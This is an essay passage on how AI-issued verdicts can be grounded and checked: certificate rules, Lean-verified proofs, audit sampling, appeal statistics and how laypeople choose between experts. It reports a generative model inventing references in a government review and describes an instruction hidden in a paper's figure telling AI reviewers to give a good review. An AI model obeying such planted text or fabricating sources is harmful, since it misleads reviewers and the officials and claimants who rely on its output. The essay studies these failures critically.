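The two kinds of complaint can be hard to separate, because the certified range depends on assumptions about how to value a benefit. Suppose an oil company lent Fable 5 million dollars for a year without interest. If the appraiser counts the whole loan, the benefit is ten times the threshold. If she counts only the interest he saved, at 5 per cent, the benefit is 250,000 dollars, which is below the threshold. An auditor who reruns the calculation will confirm whichever figure the assumption produces. Since this technical-looking assumption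 decides the case, citizens need to be able to challenge it in the same way as the threshold.

### What a yes-or-no system promises

Many buyers would prefer software that always gives a definite answer. Jülich's "design lemma" proves what such a system commits its operator to. Suppose the system answers "Asserted" or "Denied" for every case in its declared scope, within its declared computing limits, and an adequate certificate settles every answer, so that a denial rests on a real refutation. Then the operator has a procedure that can decide every case in that scope and show the grounds for each decision.

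The proof starts by running the system on an arbitrary case. The system always stops with an answer, and its log always contains a certificate that settles that answer. The log is finite and an auditor can complete each check, so the procedure is to run the system and then search its log until the auditor finds the certificate.

The lemma implies that if the available evidence can't settle some of the benefits office's files, no system can both answer every file and back every answer with a certificate. The office could then issue verdicts without grounds, or treat a lack of proof as a refutation, which would mean telling the claimant that her declaration is false because nobody has shown it to be true. It could also exclude the difficult files from the scope. Jülich would rather keep the files in and let the system answer "Undetermined".

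He fairly described the lemma in the earlier version as elementary and purely diagnostic. An office can't use it to determine which of its files the evidence can settle. He also doesn't assume that the lease case meets the lemma's conditions, since two official bodies might reach opposite findings that both count under the standard. But the lemma gives buyers a good question to ask any vendor who promises a certain answer every time.

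It also shows why a low rate of "Undetermined" doesn't by itself indicate quality. Jülich imagines two versions of the chatbot whose abstentions fall by the same amount. One now has records that settle open cases, while the other treats every question that needs a congressional finding as out of scope. He therefore wants operators to log exclusions separately and outsiders to audit any change to the contract.

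A system that answers "Undetermined" must also give at least one of five reasons:

- **U-EVIDENCE:** the public record doesn't contain enough grounds that count under the standard. One of the claimant's payroll returns may be missing.
- **U-ADEQUACY:** a certificate doesn't fit the case or fails another requirement. The return may belong to someone else. This reason also applies if nobody has a defensible way to divide the claim into parts that a system could test.
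- **U-MODEL:** the certified numbers don't settle the comparison, as with the range of 300,000 to 800,000 dollars.
- **U-COMPUTE:** the system reached its limits before it found and verified a certificate that settles the matter.
- **U-CONFLICT:** the system has adequate, forcing certificates for both sides. Two official registers might support opposite answers.

The reasons matter because they call for different responses. If a return is missing, the claimant can ask her employer for it. If the system ran out of computing time, she has nothing to supply, and the office should not hold the answer against her.

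### Isn't a good record of accuracy enough?

Jülich asks AI systems to produce certificates for their assertions, though people make assertions without them. One reason is that a person who asserts something commits to backing it up, an idea he draws from the philosopher Robert Brandom. A language model doesn't mean or acknowledge anything, so the certificate has to give people something else to question. Jülich also follows the philosopher Seth Lazar in seeing AI systems as intermediaries that hold power over people, which makes an unchecked verdict an unjustified use of power. And he worries that people who receive finished verdicts get less practice in weighing reasons for themselves.

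The argument about commitment is weaker than it looks, because a ministry can put its name to the software's verdicts and commit to backing them up. The argument about power is better, but it applies to human officials too. A caseworker who accuses a claimant of lying should also have to show why. Jülich cites a US regulation that requires lenders to give, or offer to give, specific reasons when they refuse credit. So his rule is much stricter than the norms of conversation, but not obviously stricter than what we should expect of an official.

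Reliabilists would reject the whole demand that an AI system show its grounds. Reliabilism is the view, associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't say how the process works. On this view, the shopper who trusts the grocer's scale would gain nothing from a certificate.

Requiring certificates could even lead to more mistakes. Suppose a system answers all 10,000 files in a year and gets 97 per cent right, making 300 mistakes. Under Jülich's rule it might answer only 6,000, with 60 mistakes, and leave the other 4,000 to caseworkers. If the caseworkers get one in ten wrong, they add 400 mistakes, for a total of 460. These figures are invented, but anyone who wants to introduce the rule should have to find the real ones.

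Still, the 97 per cent figure is itself a claim that needs grounds. Someone measured it on particular people, and the claimant belongs to many groups. The software might be right about 91 per cent of shift workers, 98 per cent of people in her district and 99 per cent of people who have claimed for more than a year. The office can't tell from the overall record which of these rates to apply to her. Jülich makes the general point that many statistical guarantees hold relative to a reference class, while his rule requires grounds for the specific claim. A track record also doesn't show when an employer's correction has removed the grounds against her.

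A good record can justify a caseworker in believing that a flag is probably right and looking into it, but not in telling the claimant that the matter is closed. The reliabilist is right that nobody needs a certificate when little is at stake or when a second reading is easy to get, as it is at the grocer's.

The two sides are also closer than they first appear, since Jülich lets a certificate include evidence of reliability. An office could try to exploit this by declaring that a high score from an accurate system is enough evidence. His rule would not forbid so weak a standard in advance, but the office would have to publish it, and the claimant could then challenge it openly.

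### Proofs and permanent records

Jülich offers his rule as a normative principle and reports no trial of it. The closest evidence comes from systems that share only part of his design. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) describes one of these, EG-VAR, which answers questions about tables of data. A language model looks up values with software that records every lookup, then proposes a proof of its answer. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, accepts the proof only if it derives the answer from the recorded lookups and an audited mapping from table cells to facts about the world. If Lean accepts no proof, EG-VAR abstains. An outsider can recheck an accepted proof without rerunning the language model.

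Ren tested this on 120 unambiguous questions. When the researchers supplied the formal version of each question, EG-VAR answered all 120 correctly, while the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) with the same tools but no proofs got 114 right. They also drastically altered some tables to contradict common knowledge, for example by setting Italy's national income at 50 dollars. EG-VAR followed the table on all 20 questions about these tables, while Sonnet with tools alone did so on 16 and gave the real-world answer on the other 4. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the table on all 20 without proofs, so the advantage may depend on the model.

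The results were worse when a language model also had to translate each question into formal terms, as it would in real use. With Sonnet, Ren counts 101 of the 120 answers as correct and attributes 4 failures to mistranslation. With the larger Claude Opus, 105 were correct and 2 were mistranslations. In the remaining cases, EG-VAR abstained or gave up, the question was ambiguous, or the benchmark's own answer was wrong. These extra categories make the comparison with the 114 rough, but it suggests that the reliabilist is right to worry about what is lost by demanding proofs.

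The altered tables also show that a proof guarantees little about the world. EG-VAR can correctly label a claim "verified" when the table behind it is absurd, and a wrong mapping can likewise certify a wrong claim. Checking a proof also doesn't explain to a citizen why 500,000 dollars is the right threshold. Jülich, who cites the system, shares its practice of abstaining but also asks whether the source has public standing and whether people can contest the result.

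*Symposium* (Pratt, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. It describes a shared record for research groups that use AI agents as scientists. Every argument an agent publishes has a named author and states its claims, evidence, assumptions and purpose. Nobody can alter an entry, so corrections appear as new entries. An agent can still publish a bad argument, because Pratt leaves all judgement to the group's members. He thinks trust depends on the purpose, so evidence that justifies a cheap follow-up experiment may be too weak for a clinical recommendation.

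That suits a laboratory, where colleagues can read an argument and decide how much to rely on it. It would not protect the claimant, because the office acts on the software's result whether or not she finds it convincing. Pratt's examples are also synthetic, so they illustrate such a record without testing whether it helps people judge AI research.

### What a valid certificate can hide

The rule applies only to claims that someone has identified, and claims are hard to identify in free text. A chatbot might write that Fable's bank balance "grew remarkably fast that spring", which accuses him without asserting anything that needs a certificate. Jülich accepts that his rule covers such insinuations only if the system recognises the claim behind them. Templates and fixed forms make claims easier to identify, but they don't deal with a chatbot that influences people through its tone or by choosing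 which true facts to mention. Jülich leaves that problem to other safeguards.

Abstention can do harm too. A benefits office may have a legal deadline for deciding a claim while the system still returns "Undetermined". The rule doesn't cover whether to pay in the meantime, so the office needs a separate policy for that, and a bad one could leave the claimant without rent money even though nobody has accused her of anything. Because poorly recorded groups may face more of these delays, Jülich wants operators to track abstentions by group and guarantee a quick route to a human decision.

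An "Undetermined" that stands for a long time can itself look like an accusation against the person named. He therefore suggests that the system also test narrower allegations, such as that Fable took a particular payment for a particular lease. Fable could disprove that allegation by showing that the payment never reached him, without accounting for every gift he ever received.

The most serious weakness concerns the committee. If Fable's political rivals controlled it and wanted him convicted, they could falsely find that he traded the lease for money, and release only the records that support a high valuation. The report would be authentic, the finding would concern the right lease, and the range would lie above the threshold. So an auditor who checked the certificate would approve it, and the chatbot would announce that the allegation was warranted. Jülich concedes all this, and says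 that such a finding would "launder compromised evidential authority into contractually licensed assertion".

More technical checking doesn't help. *Warrant Certificate Authorities (WCA)* (Bondar, 2026), an individual's informational draft still in progress, proposes that certifying bodies vouch for the sources an AI agent consults, much as existing authorities vouch for the identity of websites. Each source would sign its answers cryptographically so that any alteration could be detected. Bondar states that the scheme does not protect against a source that supplies false information or colludes with the body that certified it. The captured committee's signature would therefore be valid even on a false answer.

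Institutions can make capture somewhat less likely, but the certificate can show citizens only that the verdict depends on the committee. Someone then has to become suspicious, find out who sat on the committee and ask which records it withheld. Jülich admits that this requires the same public capacities whose decline led him to propose the rule.

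## Is it enough that anyone could check, if few people do?

A falsified committee report or a bad payroll match comes to light only if someone looks for it, but that person doesn't have to be the one the claim is about. If everyone is free to check, any curious or hostile reader could expose a false claim, and people who never check benefit from those who do. The claimant would then need neither a degree in statistics nor an official panel to protect her. How well this works depends on how many people check and whether they are all looking at the same thing.

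### Proofs that a laptop can check

Open checking works best in mathematics. An author who writes a proof in Lean, which EG-VAR also uses, spells out every step in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, then tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones and the accepted axioms. Anyone can download the files and rerun the test without following the argument or trusting its author, because the computer rechecks the whole proof.

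The kernel can't test whether the formal statement means what the author says it means. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone translating it into Lean carelessly defines "prime" to include every odd number. The statement is now trivial, since any even number above 2 is 1 plus another odd number. Lean will accept a very short proof of it, and the file may still carry Goldbach's name. Anyone who knows what a prime is could find this mistake by reading the definition, but in research mathematics the definitions can be long, and few people may know the subject well enough to judge them.

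On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. It said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was including machine-checkable versions of many of the proofs, written in Lean. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42 per cent of the results had a complete Lean proof, and that four days after the release nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives a lower count of 127 solved problems with Lean code, perhaps because it leaves out partial results. On either count, most of the results had no machine-checked proof.

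OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others. It isn't clear who found the error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that experts did, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it discovered the problems in an internal audit. If outsiders found the error, open checking worked quickly, but if OpenAI found it, the company could have done so before publishing anything.

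Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, found even the list of abstracts overwhelming, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He thought only seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to prove correct or repairable, but he also expected some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Infobae, he worried about the proofs that nobody had yet verified in Lean, which were more than half of the total.

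### When the proof is right and the paper may not be

A valid Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the written proof it comes with is correct, either. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a wrong proof of a true statement, that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write that proof in Lean. The wrong proof factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas p(0) is 1. The chatbot found the correct factors and returned a valid Lean proof. A reader who saw "verified in Lean" next to the original text would have concluded that the text was sound.

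They found a similar mismatch in a much more important proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down after a finite time. One step in the written proof bounds the size of a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so Lean has verified a weaker bound than the written one. In another step, the written and Lean versions differ in both the bound and the argument for it.

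Bastounis and colleagues think the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct. They don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, but they think it still needs ordinary peer review. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The mismatch may not matter much to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters to a mathematician who wants to use the paper's stronger bound in her own work.

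A better translation program would help, but no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully. Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving the ambiguities in such texts is, in general, harder than predicting whether any given computer program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no algorithm can do. Their proof rules out only a method that works for every text. An expert can still compare one theorem with its Lean version, and AI can help her do it. The researchers had to suspect this step in the Navier–Stokes paper before they could ask a chatbot about it, but the chatbot then found the missing derivative in under four minutes.

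Lean also doesn't check who had an idea first. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, each with a formal proof that a machine could recheck. Experts who read OpenAI's paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it. Lean could not have found this, because it only tests whether an argument is valid.

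Open access at least let the experts find these faults. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had proved another famous result, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics. According to Hindustan Times, the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until the company releases the text, nobody else can find a mistake the five miss, however good they are, and if they approve the proof, everyone else has only their word for it.

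### How much can a sample tell us?

thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, argues that OpenAI's checking must be fairly good, since many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would have found a lot more by now if there were many to find. This is reasonable, but its force depends on how many manuscripts people have worked through properly. If one manuscript in twenty had a fatal flaw and experts had carefully checked twenty at random, they would still have had a 36 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong.

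To see where this figure comes from, suppose that a share f of all claims is defective. A claim picked at random is sound with probability 1 − f, and n random picks are all sound with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. So the chance of finding at least one defect is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose the benefits office's software issues 30,000 reports a year and 1 per cent of them are defective. If outsiders check 300 reports at random, their chance of finding at least one defect is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The total number of reports hardly matters, since the same 300 checks would work about as well for 3 million reports with the same defect rate. A small audit team can therefore learn a lot about a very large system.

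The claimant, by contrast, wants to know whether anyone will find the mistake in her own report. The 300 checks cover only 1 per cent of the 30,000 reports, so if hers is defective, there is a 99 per cent chance that nobody will check it. On average, the checkers will find 3 of the 300 defective reports and miss the other 297. The public will almost certainly learn that the software makes mistakes, but nearly everyone it has wronged will get no help.

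These figures assume that checkers notice and report every defect. But a volunteer may not know whom to tell, and a contractor may not want to annoy the office that hires him. If checkers notice only half the defects and report only half of those, each check on a defective report has a one-in-four chance of exposing it, so the effective share of defects drops from 1 per cent to 0.25 per cent.

| Reports checked, out of 30,000 | Chance of finding a defect with perfect checkers | Chance of exposing a defect with these weaker checkers | Chance that anyone checks a particular claimant's report |
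|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 12% | 0.17% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 0.33% |
| 300 | 95% | 53% | 1% |
| 1,200 | over 99.9% | 95% | 4% |

The weaker checkers need four times as many checks to get back to 95 per cent, and even that assumes they miss defects by chance. If they all miss the same kind of defect, more checks won't help. For example, an employer may have typed 1,400 euros instead of 900 on a payroll return. Checkers who only compare the software's figures with the returns will approve that report every time.

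Volunteers also don't choose what to check at random. Buzzard read the manuscripts in number theory because that is his field. Choosing can work much better than random sampling when people know where to look, as when an adviser hears that two women share a payroll number and goes straight to their files. But people also choose what interests them, so a claimed advance on a famous problem attracts experts worldwide, while a report about a shift worker's income in March is unlikely to attract anyone.

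How much finding one defect helps other people depends on its cause. If all 300 defective reports come from the same fault in how the software matches names, finding one can lead the office to the other 299. If one report is wrong because a woman's sister repaid a loan and another because a different woman's employer made a typing error, correcting the first does nothing to fix the second.

The possibility of a check may also make an office more careful, which would help even the people whose reports nobody checks. But publishing the files is not enough to achieve this. Suppose the office saves 20 euros each time it skips a phone call to an employer, and outsiders check one file in a hundred. Skipping calls would still save the office money on average unless being caught cost it more than 2,000 euros. If the checkers expose only a quarter of the skipped calls in the files they check, being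 caught would have to cost more than 8,000 euros.

### Do people follow the links?

Many AI systems now cite sources beside their answers, which makes checking very easy. Jülich cites a preregistered experiment by Knor and colleagues (2026), who fixed their plan of analysis before running the study. They found that signs of verifiability, such as cited sources, did not make people significantly more likely to choose to verify answers to political search queries. This result counts against the hope that people will start checking once the sources are in front of them, though the experiment could have missed a small effect.

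Browsing records suggest that few people follow the links in AI summaries. The Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, tracked the browsing of 900 adults in the United States in March 2025. When a Google results page included an AI summary, people clicked on a link in the summary in only about 1 per cent of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits to those pages, compared with 15 per cent when there was no summary. Searches that produce a summary may differ from those that don't, so the summary may not explain the whole gap. Many searches also need no checking, and someone who clicks may just want to read more. Both the summaries and people's habits may have changed since March 2025.

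A rate of 1 per cent could still be enough for an answer that many people see. If 100,000 people read the same false summary, about 1,000 will follow a link, and only one of them needs to notice the mistake and get the company to fix it. But a chatbot often writes a new answer for each person who asks. If it tells one voter something false about a candidate for the town council, perhaps nobody else will see that sentence, so the voter can't rely on more careful readers to catch the mistake.

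Jülich uses the experiment to argue that the grounds should be in place before a system asserts anything, since a public verdict reaches many people who will never contest it. The result also raises a problem for his own proposal, because there is little reason to expect people who don't open links to open a certificate, even though it contains much more than a list of links. He can reply that a certificate gives the few who do want to object something specific to challenge. That is a good reply, but it makes the public depend on those few people and on their choosing the claims that matter.

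### Do people object when the mistake costs them something?

Someone who has lost money or medical care has far more reason to act than someone reading a search result. Data from American health insurance give an idea of how often people object to such losses. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers use public money to run health plans for older and disabled people, and they often require approval before a patient receives a treatment.

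KFF, an American health policy research organisation, counted nearly 50 million such decisions in 2023. The insurers refused about 3.2 million requests in full or in part. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of these refusals (about 375,000), and 81.7 per cent of the appeals (about 306,000) succeeded at least partly. They did not appeal the other refusals, which numbered more than 2.8 million.

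The 82 per cent figure can't be applied to all the refusals, because people don't appeal at random. Doctors are more likely to appeal when they think the case is strong, and patients whose requests were hopeless may not appeal. Some appeals also succeed because the doctor sends a document that was missing from the first request, so the insurer may have had adequate grounds for the original refusal.

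Even so, it is hard to believe that nearly all the unchallenged refusals were correct. If appeals would have reversed only one in ten of them, that would be about 280,000 more reversals, almost as many as there actually were. Nobody can work out the true number from the appeal figures alone. To estimate it, someone would have to review a random sample of the unchallenged refusals. That would show how common the mistakes are, but patients outside the sample would still be without their treatment.

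Patients have an advantage over most people targeted by the benefits software, because a doctor who knows the case can write the appeal for them. The claimant would have to find out for herself that she can appeal, and prepare the appeal while worrying about the rent. A low appeal rate may mean that people accept the decisions, but it may also mean that they are ill, busy or afraid, or don't know they can object, so an office that takes silence as agreement will think its decisions are better than they are.

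### One reader in Sydney

Sometimes a single reader is enough to expose errors. The Australian government paid the consultancy Deloitte about 440,000 Australian dollars to review the computer system behind its penalties for jobseekers, and published the report in 2025. Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book by a law professor he knew of. He had never heard of the book, and its title had little to do with her field. The book did not exist, and the report contained other false references and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

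The press took up the story. Deloitte produced a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a generative AI model, and agreed to repay part of its fee. Rudge didn't have to redo the review, and he had no official role in checking it. He could find the false references because the government had put the report online and he knew enough about the subject to think the book was odd. Once he spoke up, anyone could confirm the problem by searching a library catalogue. Everyone who might have relied on the references benefited, including people who had never heard of the report.

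The case also shows how much open access can leave to luck. The government had accepted the report before an outsider found the mistakes. If the model had invented a dull title by an obscure author, Rudge might have read past it. The errors he found were in the references rather than the conclusions, and the department said that the corrections didn't affect the report's recommendations. A reader who could search a library catalogue still couldn't tell whether the references had never supported the recommendations or the recommendations had lost some of their support. A jobseeker also couldn't learn from the corrections whether the system had penalised her wrongly.

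Finding citations to nonexistent papers no longer has to depend on luck. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports on an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. At the 2026 rate, a reader who checked every reference in 300 random papers would have about a 66 per cent chance of finding a false one. Topaz's team used AI to help search the whole collection rather than a sample.

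People can manipulate some automatic checkers by writing instructions for them. The same Retraction Watch page describes how Nick Brown, who investigates problems in scientific papers, found an instruction for AI reviewers to give a paper a good review, hidden in a figure in tiny letters of the same colour as the graph. A human reader would probably not have noticed the instruction, and would not have followed it anyway. Software that only looks up references in a catalogue would not have followed it either, but it can't judge whether a real reference supports the sentence that cites it.

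### Which errors remain

Open access works well for catching errors in something that many people share, such as a proof, a published report or the rule that the benefits office applies to everyone. One capable person who finds an error can tell the rest, who can often confirm it with much less work than it took to find. This works even better when finding an error brings credit, as it does in mathematics, or when some people want to disprove the claim. For such errors, it doesn't matter much that few people check, as long as at least one of them understands the subject and the publisher has to respond.

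Even when anyone could check, nobody may do it if the work is tedious and they gain nothing from it. Experts might never compare each formal statement in a public repository with the original problem, and statisticians might never test a published matching rule on shift workers. Someone has to give them the time and a reason to do this. Outsiders also won't notice that the committee left a document out of what it published unless they already know the document exists.

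Errors in individual cases are much harder to catch this way. The claimant's records are private and an auditor may never select her file, so she may be the only person who can notice the mistake. Besides showing her the records, the office has to tell her that it has flagged her and make objecting easy enough that she can do it in the week she loses her payments.

She can't protect herself in the same way against a fault in the software. She has to hope someone competent looks at it and speaks up. If a statistician says the software treats shift workers unfairly, and the vendor's statistician says it doesn't, she can download both reports, but she still has to decide whom to believe.

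## How can a layperson tell which expert to rely on?

The audit office's statistician reports that the software flags honest shift workers three times as often as honest salaried staff, while the vendor's statistician reports that it flags both groups at about the same rate. The claimant could side with the better statistician, but the obvious way to identify that person is to check who gets the statistics right, and she can't judge that.

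A layperson who has to choose between statisticians might ask a more eminent one to decide. She then needs a reason to think this person is competent and honest, and if only another statistician can give her one, the chain of experts never ends. A ministry that appoints a panel to supervise its auditors has the same problem. The problem is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

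Goldman (2001) argues in *Experts* that a layperson can sometimes tell which expert to rely on. He replies to Hardwig, who called a layperson's reliance on experts blind, that she may have reasons to believe one expert's grounds are better than the other's, even if she can't follow either. He compares her to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but she can find out whether each witness was there and how good his eyesight is. For intellectual experts, Goldman lists five kinds of evidence: their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, how other experts rate them (which includes their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

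The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). She proposes that citizens assess experts' training, honesty and responses to criticism, then check whether the trustworthy ones agree. Using global warming as her example, she argues that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can do this easily.

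### What she can find out about the two statisticians

Much of each report is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the claimant can't judge its truth from her own knowledge. She can't tell, for instance, whether the audit office weighted its sample correctly. But part of the dispute may be exoteric, or open to outsiders. Suppose the vendor's statistician counted a flag as wrong only if the person appealed and won, while the audit office phoned employers. The claimant can see without any statistics that the vendor's method leaves out everyone who was wrongly flagged and never appealed. If shift workers find it harder to appeal, this could explain the whole disagreement.

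A layperson can also watch how two experts answer each other. If one rebuts every objection and the other leaves one unanswered, Goldman treats this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first knows more. In Anderson's example of a similar test, a palaeontologist answers the claim that there are no transitional fossils by listing the ancestors of the whale, and the person denying evolution repeats the claim. Even a reader who knows nothing about whales can see that the second person hasn't responded to the evidence.

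This test detects only crude evasion. The vendor's statistician could say that the audit office's weights are unstable in small districts, which would sound like a proper reply even if it were false. Goldman also warns that quick, smooth answers may come from debating practice or good coaching.

A layperson needs no statistical training to find out who pays a statistician. Goldman cites a study by Friedberg and colleagues (1999) of published research on new cancer drugs. In that research, 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias needn't explain the whole gap, because companies may have picked more promising drugs to study, but the gap is large enough to make it worth checking who pays an expert.

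The vendor's statistician has an obvious interest in approving the software, and the audit office's statistician might also gain from uncovering a scandal. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero considers what to do when every available expert may have biases or interests that differ from the layperson's, which he suggests is often the case. In that situation, the claimant can't choose by ruling out the biased expert. Even when only one expert has a conflict of interest, the conflict is a reason to doubt her but doesn't show that she is wrong.

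Credentials seem more promising because anyone can look them up. Anderson ranks people from those with no scientific training, to scientists in other fields, to active researchers in the field, to its leading figures. This ranking works well when a climate scientist disagrees with someone from another profession, but the two statisticians may have similar doctorates and publish in the same journals. It's also unclear which field matters most, since the right answer may depend on how employers file payroll returns, which neither statistician may have studied.

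A claimant who relies on credentials also has to trust the experts who granted the degrees, accepted the papers and awarded the prizes, so the regress continues. Some of Anderson's tests of honesty have the same limit. The claimant can notice that the vendor's statistician won't share data, but she may not know whether privacy law justifies the refusal. She can hardly discover plagiarism or invented figures herself, so she depends on someone else having already exposed them.

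Anderson's last step is to look for a consensus. She advises laypeople to suspend judgement until trustworthy experts broadly agree, and then to accept their view even if a few dissent. Climate science has a large literature and surveys of its researchers, but perhaps three people have ever tested the benefits software. Suspending judgement may be the right attitude for the claimant, but it won't settle whether the office should keep withholding her money.

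### How much a second opinion adds

Suppose the vendor hires another firm, which also approves the software. Two experts now side with the vendor and one with the audit office. Goldman argues that such a count is weak evidence by itself. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a thousand of them provide no more evidence than he does alone.

He shows this with Bayes' rule, which says how far evidence should change a belief. Let H be the claim that the software is sound, and let X and Y stand for the two auditors' reports that it is. What matters is how much more likely the reports are if H is true than if it is false:

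P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The last fraction measures how much evidence the second auditor adds. If she always copies the first auditor, she agrees with him whether or not the software is sound, so the fraction equals 1 and her approval adds nothing. The same is true if she copies him only 80 per cent of the time, provided she is as likely to do so when he is wrong as when he is right. Her approval is further evidence only if she is more likely to agree with him when he is right than when he is wrong.

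The same point applies to missed defects. Suppose each of two checkers misses a defect 20 per cent of the time. If their misses are independent, both miss it in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4 per cent, of cases. If their misses are correlated, the chance is higher. Write p for each checker's miss rate and ρ for the correlation, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. Then

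P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p) = 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12

for a correlation of 0.5. The term p(1 − p) is the variance of one checker's result, scored 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Multiplying it by ρ gives the covariance, which is the amount by which the chance of a joint miss exceeds p². So the correlation triples the share of defects that escape both checkers. Once the first has missed a defect, the second misses it 60 per cent of the time instead of 20.

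Suppose the claimant starts out thinking the software is as likely to be sound as defective. Each auditor approves defective software 20 per cent of the time and sound software 90 per cent of the time, and the correlation is the same in both cases.

| Who approves the software | Chance of this if it is defective | Chance of this if it is sound | Chance that it is sound, given the approval |
|---|---|---|---|
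| One auditor | 20% | 90% | 82% |
| Two independent auditors | 4% | 81% | 95% |
| Two auditors with a correlation of 0.5 | 12% | 85.5% | 88% |
| One auditor and a second who copies the first | 20% | 90% | 82% |

Hiring more auditors may not help much. A correlation of 0.5 could arise if, in half of all cases, every auditor relies on the same vendor files, so they all catch the defect or all miss it, and in the other half they work separately. They would then all miss the defect at least 10 per cent of the time, however many the office hired.

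Coady's *When experts disagree* argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions isn't true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Exceptions are certainly possible, because people choose whom to follow. If ten auditors adopt a colleague's method after seeing it work elsewhere, their number is some evidence for the method, even though none of them rechecks the result in question.

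The claimant can't calculate a correlation, but she can ask where each auditor got the files and whether they saw each other's results before reaching their own. According to Goldman, a second opinion can be partly independent if the second expert gathers separate evidence, or if she studies the first expert's reasons, looks for objections he overlooked, and agrees only after answering them. A firm that did neither has endorsed the vendor without adding much evidence.

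### A record that outsiders can read

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can later check some claims that only experts could judge when they were made. Few people can work out now whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Someone whose predictions of this kind keep coming true must know something that other people don't. Similarly, a driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether a mechanic's repair worked.

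An office could create such a record for its auditors. It could draw 200 new files of flagged shift workers and, before anyone phones the employers, ask both statisticians to write down how many of the declarations will prove correct. If the audit office's statistician writes 60, the vendor's writes 20, and the employers confirm 57, the claimant can see that the audit office's statistician came closer. She still has to trust that someone drew the files fairly and made the calls honestly, but a journalist or a claimants' group could watch both steps without any training in statistics.

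One good prediction may be luck. Goldman points out that luck is a poor explanation when a question has very many possible answers, such as which of thousands of medicines will cure a patient. Luck is a better explanation when the question is yes-or-no. If 32 consultants each guess the answers to five yes-or-no questions, on average one will get all five right, and the vendor can hire that consultant. The claimant therefore needs to see the whole record, including the failures.

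This evidence stops the regress because it rests on results that a non-expert can observe. Goldman argues that once outsiders have verified a few experts by their results, they also have reason to trust the people those experts train or recommend. A credential therefore has some value if the chain of training or recommendation behind it leads back to results that outsiders could check, which a chain of panels that only approve one another does not.

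Goldman admits that laypeople can seldom get experts' track records. A juror, for instance, can't leave the courtroom to investigate the witnesses. Choosing a fair test may also take expertise, since an auditor who predicts only that the software will add up payslips correctly will build a perfect record without showing any skill. And some disputed questions never become ones a layperson can check, such as whether 10 per cent is a fair threshold, which can't be settled by phoning an employer.

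Laypeople can therefore use these criteria more confidently to rule out a bad expert than to choose between two good ones. This is still useful if, for example, the vendor's statistician has refused every test.

### Do people follow the better argument?

Some of the best evidence on how laypeople judge rival arguments comes from AI safety research, where researchers worry that people will have to supervise systems that know more than they do. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person decides who is right. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. Researchers usually compare such debates with a single AI adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time.

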